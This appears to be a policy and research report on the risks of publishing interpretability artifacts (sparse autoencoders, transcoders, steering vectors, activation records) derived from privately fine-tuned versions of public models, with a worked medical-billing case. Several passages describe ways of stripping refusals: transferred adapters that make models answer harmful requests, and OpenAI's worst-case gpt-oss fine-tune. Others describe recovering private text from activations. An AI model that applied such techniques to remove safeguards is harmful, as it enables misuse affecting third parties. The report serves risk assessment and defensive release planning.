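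Averages also understate what an outsider could achieve, because the outsider can choose the recipient model. With Command-V's best adapter for removing refusals, taken from Qwen2.5-7B, other models answered an average of 41% of harmful requests in one test set, but Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 81%. The maps take so little compute that someone could try a published artifact in dozens of public models and keep the one where it worked best.

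## What has been released, and which rules cover it

Nearly all downloadable interpretability artifacts come from models whose weights were already public. These artifacts can save outsiders work, but they can't reveal an ability that the developer withheld, because outsiders already have the model. Artifacts from private models are much rarer, and most of those models have no public base model that outsiders could apply the artifacts to.

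### The main public collections

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* provided SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for selected layers of the 27B model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended this to all layers of five Gemma 3 models. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Alibaba's collection, the newest large collection from a model developer. The interpretability company Goodfire has published smaller sets, as has the research group EleutherAI in its *Sparse Autoencoders* collection. Every model in the table has public weights.

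| Publisher | Models | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 (2B to 27B), Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) | SAEs and transcoders |
| Alibaba | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models (1.7B to 35B) | SAEs for every layer |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b, a DNA model and an image generator | SAEs for selected layers |
| EleutherAI | Pythia models, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | SAEs and a transcoder |

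These collections can be larger than the models they describe. Alibaba released two SAEs for each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, with about 65,000 features per SAE. At 16 bits per number, they would take up about 77 GB, nearly five times as much as the model.

Transcoders call for more caution than SAEs if the model is private. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it stores an approximation of what the layer computes. An outsider with transcoders for every layer of a restricted model could replace the base model's MLP layers with them, and so copy, approximately, much of what fine-tuning had changed. Errors would build up from layer to layer, and the attention layers would still be the base model's. However, the main reason to expect little from an SAE is that it leaves out the layers that perform the model's computation, whereas a full set of transcoders approximates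 the MLP layers.

A dictionary for a public model can still reflect private data. Deng and colleagues trained theirs on text from Alibaba's in-house pre-training data, so which features it contains depends partly on documents that nobody outside the company has seen. This leaks much less than transferring an ability would, since the public model was also trained on Alibaba's data.

They also report a failed experiment that is relevant to what an outsider could do with a dictionary. They tried to use feature steering to generate better solutions for reinforcement learning, but found that it was not enough to produce correct answers on tasks that need precise multi-step reasoning. They then used steering to produce bad examples, using certain features to make the model repeat itself endlessly. Training against those examples reduced the repetition much faster than ordinary reinforcement learning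 did. In their experience, undesirable behaviour is easier to induce than correct answers.

### Shared vectors and the software that loads them

Steering vectors are shared on a smaller scale. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) describes ready-made vectors for Llama 3, Mistral Large, Mixtral, Qwen1.5 and miqu on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. A user of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on a home computer, can apply a downloaded vector with a single command-line option. Two Python libraries, repeng and steering-vectors, can both make and apply vectors.

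Miqu is unusual because it began as a private model. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said in early 2024 that a customer's employee had leaked it, and that Mistral had retrained it from Llama 2, a public Meta model. So hobbyists have shared vectors made from a company's private version of a public model. But those vectors reveal little, because anyone who wants what Mistral added can use the leaked weights.

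Dictionaries are about as easy to use. SAELens, a free library, downloads published SAEs by name. EleutherAI's software, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, trains new SAEs and can train existing ones further. A company could use it to adapt a public dictionary to its private model in a few hours. Publishing the adapted dictionary would make it easier for outsiders to see which features had changed.

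Some artifacts can be used without being downloaded. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets visitors steer models in the browser and search more than 50 million features and vectors. In October 2026 it listed 40 models, including versions of Gemma, Qwen, Llama, OLMo and gpt-oss. Anthropic had contributed several of the site's featured tools, but none of the 40 models was a version of Claude. The companies with the most capable private models therefore seem willing to share methods and to demonstrate them on models that are already public.

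### Artifacts from models with private weights

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published research on features in their private models. In June 2024, OpenAI announced in *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* that it had found 16 million features in GPT-4, and it shared a paper, code and visualizations of the features. The visualizations show what kind of text activates a feature, but they don't give the direction needed to steer with it. The SAEs that OpenAI released for download came from GPT-2 small, a public model from 2019. Google DeepMind's researchers said they made *Gemma Scope* partly because many earlier dictionaries, including OpenAI's for GPT-4 and Anthropic's for Claude 3 Sonnet, came from proprietary models, which made it harder for others to build on the work.

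Neither GPT-4 nor Claude 3 Sonnet has a public base model that an outsider could use to map its features into other models. These releases are therefore of little use for judging what happens when a company fine-tunes a public model.

A much smaller release, Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026), comes closer. Kroonen AI trained one SAE on the public model and another on a version fine-tuned to have a particular personality. It published the first and marked the second "not released", without giving a reason. It did describe some of the differences. For example, the fine-tuned model combined real details it had memorized into plausible but fictional scenes.

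Kroonen AI also reports features found only in the fine-tuned model. That finding needs a control, because separately trained dictionaries share few features even when they come from the same model. But the release does show that such work takes little compute, since recording activations for about 50 million tokens and training an SAE on them took around four hours on one consumer graphics card.

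Companies may also keep fine-tuned models private without publishing research on them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, mention Perplexity's Deep Research, a commercial product that searches the web and writes reports. Public statements imply that Perplexity built it on DeepSeek-R1, either by fine-tuning the model or by adding software around it. If Perplexity fine-tuned the model, the result is a commercial example of a restricted model with a public base. Goodfire has published two SAEs for DeepSeek-R1, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics, so dictionaries for the public base already exist.

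### The dangerous fine-tune that OpenAI withheld

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI used a restricted model, in the full sense, in their own study. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, they fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, to estimate what a capable attacker might do with the public version. They assumed the attacker had expertise in reinforcement learning and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but lacked the means to train such a model from scratch.

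They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to answer difficult questions while browsing the web. The training data included public and internal biology datasets, and laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions.

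On one set of long-form biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the fine-tuned model scored above human experts. Much of that gain must have come from removing refusals rather than from greater ability. On finding errors in laboratory protocols, where refusals were not the main obstacle, the fine-tuned model still scored below the experts despite training aimed at this weakness. Overall, it did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk.

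Wallace and colleagues published the scores and a general account of the training, but not the fine-tuned weights. They judged that the benefits of transparency outweighed the risk of their description helping attackers, because they shared "only high-level details".

Judging by the experiments on behaviour, a difference vector from this model would probably have removed refusals in the public gpt-oss. It would have been much less likely to transfer the ability to find errors in a protocol, and it couldn't have provided the facts the model looked up while browsing. An outsider could also remove the refusals without OpenAI's help, and Wallace and colleagues point out that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

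METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release. OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table lists eight. The review did not cover whether OpenAI should release the weights, and OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, and OpenAI had METR remove one reference to an unpublished draft.

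METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for high biological and chemical capability. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders could therefore see how the fine-tuned model scored on each test, but not what score would have stopped the release.

### What Goodfire and Alibaba did about misuse

Goodfire has given one of the few specific accounts of safety measures for an interpretability product. Its paid service, Ember, let customers steer Llama models with SAE features. McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* says that before releasing Ember, the company removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. The company also filtered users' inputs and the models' outputs, and let safety researchers apply for access to study the removed features.

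These measures depended on Goodfire running the model. In January 2025 the company also released the SAEs behind Ember as downloads, which it described in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Anyone who runs them on their own computer avoids any filters on the service's inputs and outputs. The announcement describes quality checks, including whether steering could make a model talk like a pirate or sound anxious, but mentions no checks for misuse. It also doesn't say whether the downloads include the features Goodfire removed from Ember.

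Filtering features out of an SAE may not matter much for a public model, because anyone can train another SAE that includes them. It might protect a private model more, but it would rely on labels that often describe features badly. The remaining features could also combine to produce nearly the same direction as a removed one.

A service is also easier to withdraw than a download. Goodfire had retired its SAE demonstration and the API that let other programs use its SAEs by February 2026, according to a note added to its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. The SAEs could still be downloaded from its Hugging Face page later that year, and Goodfire can't take back the copies people had already made.

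Alibaba relies on terms of use. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability research "does not yet provide sufficient safeguards against misuse". Their statement prohibits using such tools outside scientific research "to interfere with model capabilities", or to produce harmful content, and violators lose their authorization. These terms might deter a company, which has assets and a reputation to lose, but would do little to deter an anonymous user. By contrast, the licence for *Gemma Scope* lets people reuse the SAEs for almost any purpose if they give credit.

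### How rules written for models apply to artifacts

Some rules depend on what a model can do, some on how much computing power went into it, and others on whether a file contains weights. An artifact could meet one of these criteria but not the others.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets its thresholds by capability. According to Wallace and colleagues, a model reaches the high threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they already have, in creating known biological threats. By that standard, help from old weights with a vector added counts the same as help from new weights. OpenAI could therefore assess an artifact by testing the public model with the artifact in place. This would naturally extend the gpt-oss study, but the framework mainly concerns models, and the study doesn't commit OpenAI to testing artifacts separately.

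Laboratories also have security rules. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both called for stronger protection against theft of weights as models became more dangerous. Such protection controls who can access the weights, but not what a researcher with legitimate access may compute from them and publish. A company decides that when it reviews its own research.

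Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original figure is unknown, the cutoff is a third of a fixed threshold, and the lowest such threshold is 10²³ operations.

Interpretability work falls far below that threshold. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so collecting the activations for Kroonen AI's SAE took roughly 2 × 9 billion × 50 million, or about 10¹⁸, operations. Training the SAE added only a few percent. The threshold of a third of 10²³ is more than 30,000 times higher. Computing a difference vector from a few thousand prompts takes even less computation than the SAE did. Making or applying such an artifact would therefore not by itself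 make anyone a provider under the computing rule, though a publisher might have other duties. Much ordinary fine-tuning also falls below the threshold, even when it adds a dangerous skill, because the rule is based on the amount of computation used and not on what the model can do afterwards.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on the spread of AI technology that restricted exports of unpublished weights from models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the department announced that it would rescind it and not enforce it in the meantime.

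Even if the rule had been in force, it would not have covered most of the models discussed here. Training Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the limit, and a typical fine-tuning run adds very little to the total.

For larger models, a control of this kind would raise the question of what counts as a weight. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined a model weight as a numerical parameter within a model that helps determine its outputs. A steering vector arguably fits that definition once someone has installed it, since adding a constant at a layer is equivalent to changing a bias. Transcoders that replace a model's own layers would fit it even better. Recorded activations would not, because they are results of a computation, not parameters, although someone could use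 a large enough file of them to train new weights. To cover all these artifacts, a regulator would probably have to refer to what someone can rebuild from a file as well as what the file contains.

### What an incident record could show

The evidence that artifacts carry behaviour and skill comes from experiments in which researchers had both models and could measure the gap between them. An incident outside the laboratory would be much harder to recognize. Someone who adds a vector to a public model on their own computer leaves no record with the company that published the model. If the model then answers dangerous questions, an investigator would have trouble telling whether the cause was the vector, further fine-tuning or a cleverly worded prompt.

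The number of opportunities for an incident also matters. This kind of incident can happen only if a company publishes a usable artifact from a private version of a public model, and none of the releases described above clearly meets that condition.

If companies had made five such releases, each with a 20% chance of causing a detectable incident, the chance of seeing no incidents would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With 50 releases, it would be about 0.001%. A clean record would therefore become informative only if publishing artifacts from restricted models became common and people could detect the incidents.

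## Deciding whether to release an artifact

Researchers outside a company can check what it says about a private model only if it gives them something to examine. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, make this argument for publishing weights. Outside researchers can compare a developer's claims with what the model does, and groups with little money can build on existing systems. Some interpretability research also needs a model's internal states, which a chat service doesn't provide. (The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, which has a commercial interest in openness.)

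Each artifact offers some of these benefits, and larger ones usually offer more. Someone who has only a vector can measure its effect on the base model but can't check how the developer made it. With recorded activations, they can recompute the vector, train their own dictionary and see whether the developer's features reappear. But the artifacts that help most with scrutiny can also hold the most information that the developer wants to withhold.

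Publishing an artifact can also help others replicate the work. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly correct but couldn't be compared because their methods were inconsistent. Disagreements like this are hard to settle from published averages alone.

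The data for such checks needn't always come from a private model. Anthropic introduced crosscoders, but other researchers found the fault in the original training penalty by studying a public Gemma model. Public stand-ins can mislead, though. Researchers often make them by fine-tuning a model for one narrow purpose, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* warns that this leaves unrealistically strong traces. One test compared narrowly tuned chat models with the base models from before chat training. The narrow training still stood out, and an AI agent identified it about as well as it did in comparisons with the chat models before narrow tuning. Commercial fine-tuning often mixes many purposes, so researchers could learn things from a real product's artifact that they can't learn from their own test models.

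### Does interpretability favour defenders?

In a LessWrong post, Marius Hobbhahn borrows the idea of a "defender's advantage" from biosecurity, where better ventilation, for example, protects people from a virus without helping anyone make one. Hobbhahn argues that many kinds of interpretability similarly do more to make models safe than powerful.

Readers debated this in the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, another LessWrong post. One argued that publishing helps interpretability more than capabilities, because far fewer people work on interpretability. Another replied that safety and capability are "all one tech tree", because anyone who understands a model well enough to control it could probably also improve it. A third quoted the argument that tools become good when thousands of people use and repair them, so secrecy does more harm than it seems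 to.

Past research doesn't settle whether interpretability work makes models more capable. Elliot Mckernon, in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, points to two papers on improving models that cited Anthropic's interpretability work as a core motivation. According to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, no such improvement was known to have reached the leading models when the study was published. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the study of attention with numerous fundamental improvements, but it counts informal analysis as interpretability, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as interpretability.

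Most of this debate is about methods and insights, which a developer can publish with an artifact from a public model. An artifact from the restricted model adds information about that one model. Hobbhahn thinks general methods help defenders most clearly, while a thorough understanding of one specific phenomenon may give them almost no advantage. This supports publishing the method more strongly than publishing the restricted model's artifact.

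### Releases that nobody can recall

Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't undo the release. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, add that people could keep sharing existing copies even if every website stopped offering the weights. A steering vector is even harder to withdraw because the file is so small.

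The risk can also change after release. A developer can test an artifact only with the public models and training methods available at the time, and someone may later find a better way to use it. But public models keep improving, so an old artifact may soon offer nothing that newer models lack.

An artifact can also reveal information about its training data. As described earlier, difference vectors can show the topic of narrow fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* also examined models adapted to a particular field, which are closer to many commercial products. The traces in these models were weaker but still partly detectable.

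Recorded activations can reveal the text that produced them. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under mild assumptions, two different prompts practically never produce the same activation at the last token. They also give a method for recovering a prompt from one layer's activations at every token. Each activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the method recovers the tokens in order, trying candidates for each until one reproduces the recorded activation. For a 500-token text and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, this would take at most 75 million trials, and a guided search is often faster.

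The method needs the weights of the model that produced the recording, which the outsider doesn't have. The base model's weights might work instead, since fine-tuning barely changes the direction of most activations, but the matches would be approximate and the proof would no longer apply. A developer who publishes activations without the text should still assume that outsiders could recover much of the text.

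### What an outsider could do without the artifact

Kapoor and colleagues argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people could already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their assessment:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without the release.
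3. Analyse the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of the added risk.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

OpenAI made a comparison of this kind for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal harm more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a company can do little once its weights are public. On most of the biology tests, they found another open model that already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. But they fine-tuned only their own model for harm, and acknowledge that this led them to underestimate what the other open models could do. A fair test of an artifact would put equal effort into the public model with the artifact and without it.

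Measuring only marginal risk can also hide a gradual increase. If five releases each raise the score by 3 points over what the previous one made possible, each increase looks minor, but together they add 15 points. Developers should also record the absolute score.

For many kinds of fine-tuning, the outsider has alternatives that take little effort. The table shows the effort reported in individual experiments, but their results differ too much to compare that effort directly.

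| Route | Effort in one reported case | What the outsider must have |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the base model | 200 general examples, to make it give in to misleading cues | Suitable examples |
| Train vectors in the base model | 15 minutes to about three hours on a consumer graphics card, for assistant behaviour | Example conversations |
| Train with a dictionary made from the base model | About $1 and 20 minutes, for mathematical reasoning | Questions with answers |
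| Learn from another model's outputs | 10,750 examples, to train a 72B model further | Access to the other model |

The last row comes from a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and built a bilingual training set for a public Qwen model. Reuters says this kind of training, called distillation, can preserve selected skills but can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

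Companies have reported distillation on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that three Chinese developers had over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Their main targets included coding, reasoning and tool use.

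The NSA, CISA and FBI have since made broader accusations in a joint advisory of September 2026. They say six Chinese companies, including Z.AI, extracted billions of tokens, which shortened development and reduced its cost. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one of several factors.

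A company that sells access to its fine-tuned model has already exposed some of the model's skills, so a vector that recovers a small part of the gap probably adds little to what a customer could learn from a few thousand answers. But the company can see customers' requests. Anthropic traced the campaigns through request data and IP addresses, and it can ban accounts. It couldn't see someone using a downloaded vector on their own computer.

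If the company sells no access to the restricted model, outsiders can't distill it, and the artifact may be the only thing they have that carries any of the model's training.

### Private skill and dangerous knowledge

The first three routes in the table need examples or answers. For general mathematics these are freely available, so withholding a vector mostly means the outsider has to do a training run. For a commercial skill, the data may be scarce. A company might have years of decisions by insurers or engineers that nobody else can collect, and an artifact that carried the results of training on them could be worth almost as much as the data. In that case, the artifact should be compared with training on data an outsider could realistically get, not on the company's own records.

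Most of the loss in such a case is financial and falls on the developer, who can weigh it against the benefits of publishing. With dangerous knowledge, the harm falls on other people and may not grow in proportion to the gap recovered. An artifact that supplies four-fifths of a procedure could be useless, or it could supply the one step an attacker was missing. Developers therefore need to test whether the artifact helps someone overcome a real obstacle, as well as whether it raises a benchmark score.

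Much dangerous knowledge is already in textbooks, on websites or in other public models, so a vector that makes the base model discuss it may add little to what outsiders can already find. This doesn't apply to an unpublished discovery in the private training data, because outsiders would have no other source. Averaged vectors are unlikely to carry such a discovery. A file of activations recorded while the model read the private documents is more dangerous, since an outsider might recover the documents from it even if the model had learned nothing from them.

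### An order for the assessment

Some of the questions below take minutes to answer, and others need experiments. Most of the quick ones come first, so a developer can sometimes decide without running every test.

1. Find out what the fine-tuning added. Give the base model good prompts, worked examples and many attempts, then compare it with the restricted model. An outsider can get whatever the base model manages under these conditions without the artifact. Any remaining gap may be new skill or knowledge.
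2. Check whether the artifact is portable. If it isn't, ask whether an outsider could train on it, as with recorded activations. A service that returns activations on request should count as access to part of the model.
3. Ask whether anyone trained the artifact to improve performance. If so, it is in effect a small adapter, and the developer should treat its release like a release of the fine-tuned model. A small file is no safeguard here, since 80 KB of vectors trained to imitate a model's RL version recovered most of the gain. Maps that turn the base model's activations into the restricted model's belong in this group too.
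4. Estimate how much it holds. This means checking the file size and listing every text that went into the artifact, including any example passages published with a dictionary.
5. Measure the gap recovered on the base model. Try different layers and strengths, then train the base model with the artifact for as long as a serious outsider might. Repeat the procedure with an artifact made from the base model alone, and try a stronger public model as well.

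*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) says that a risk assessment for model weights must consider how people could modify the model to misuse it. Testing an artifact only as its makers intended it to be used would miss this kind of misuse.

Before the last step, the developer should also decide what result would stop the release and how to treat an unclear one. An unclear result is a reason to wait if the ability at stake is dangerous knowledge, but the developer might accept a small chance of a moderate loss if it is a commercial skill.

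### A worked case: medical billing

Suppose a company fine-tunes a public model the size of Llama-3.1-8B on 400,000 private hospital records, each with the billing codes an insurer accepted. The numbers in this case are invented, except for the file sizes, which follow from the model's dimensions.

On 2,000 new records, the base model chooses the right codes 52% of the time and the fine-tuned model 84%. An outsider could raise the base model to 66% by training it on public manuals and made-up records. The company doesn't sell access to its model. It wants to publish a paper on how the model detects billing errors, and is considering releasing a difference vector, a dictionary and a set of recorded activations.

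| Artifact (all scores invented) | Size | Base model's score with it | Gap recovered | Score from a similar method without the private model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference vector | 8 KB | 59% | 22% | 58%, with a vector made from the base model |
| Dictionary, used in training | about 1 GB | 67% | 47% | 66%, with a public dictionary |
| Recorded activations, used in training | about 82 GB | 79% | 84% | 66%, with public training examples |

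The vector is an average and wasn't trained for performance. It adds seven points, but a vector from the base model adds six, and the one-point difference is within the margin of error for 2,000 test records. Releasing the vector would reveal that the model deals with medical billing, which the company already advertises. The company can release the vector after checking that the words it promotes don't include the name of an unannounced client.

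The answer would be different if the company had used the accepted codes to train a vector inside the base model. Suppose this second vector was also 8 KB but raised the score to 77%, recovering 78% of the gap. It would contain much of what the company had paid to learn, and the company would have found the problem at the third step of the assessment, before running any test.

The company's dictionary recovers 47% of the gap, only 3 points more than a public dictionary's 44%, so it adds less risk than its lead over the difference vector suggests. Its main problem is the material that comes with it. The passages that illustrate each feature come from patients' records, and 300 of the labels describe how particular insurers reject claims. The company could publish the dictionary with examples from public text and leave out those labels. A competitor might still work out some of the insurers'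 rules from the features, though this would take time.

The activations cover 20,000 records of about 500 tokens each. Training the base model on them gives a score 13 points higher than training it on public examples, so releasing them would give away a valuable part of the skill. The company can also use the base model's weights to recover 90% of the words in a sample of records. Releasing the file would therefore expose patients' records, which is reason enough on its own to withhold it.

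The company could instead record the model's activations on 10 million tokens of ordinary web text. This file contains no patient data, and in the company's tests, training on it brings the base model to only 53%, recovering 3% of the gap. But researchers couldn't use the file to study how the model handles billing, which was the subject of the paper.

If the company did sell access, a competitor might reach 78% by training on the model's answers. Withholding the activations would then do little to protect the skill, but the patients' privacy would still rule out releasing them.

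### Releasing less than the whole artifact

A developer can choose to publish only aggregate results, such as scores, graphs and the number of features of each kind. This gives away little, unless the paper describes some internal structure precisely enough for others to train a model to reproduce it. But readers then have to trust the analysis, because they can't try a different statistical test or check whether a striking feature is a product of the method. They may need months to rebuild something similar on a public model.

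Releasing only selected features lets other researchers test particular claims. McGrath describes how Goodfire did the opposite in its steering service, removing features associated with harm and offering the rest. Both approaches limit what others can learn. If a company releases 200 of 65,536 features, outsiders can't tell how typical those 200 are, estimate how many in the full set have no clear meaning, or look for problems the company overlooked.

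Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, recommend sharing work with high potential to advance capabilities with a few trusted people and organisations first, and publishing low-risk work widely. Vetted access lets those people check the full artifact, and it suits the billing company's recordings better than any public release, if privacy rules allow it. However, it favours researchers with the right connections, and a developer could turn away its critics. Vetting can also fail. Anthropic says accounts for education, security research and start-ups were among the routes distillers exploited most often.

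If vetted researchers work on the developer's computers instead of receiving a copy of the artifact, the developer can prevent most leaks and end their access later. But the researchers then depend on the developer's software and schedule, and others can't repeat their work without getting the same access. An independent host could reduce the developer's control over who gets access, but someone would have to pay for it.

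Delaying publication keeps the choice open, because a developer can't take back a released artifact. Delay works best for commercial skills, which lose value as public models catch up. It helps less with a dangerous procedure, which may be just as harmful in two years, although the artifact will add less if other sources have published the procedure by then.

A long delay can make the artifact much less useful for research. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers of closed models regularly retire them, which has made scientific results harder to reproduce. If a developer has deleted the restricted model by the time it publishes a dictionary, nobody can check the features against the model they came from. A developer that waits could set a date for reviewing the decision and keep the model available for replication until some time after publication.
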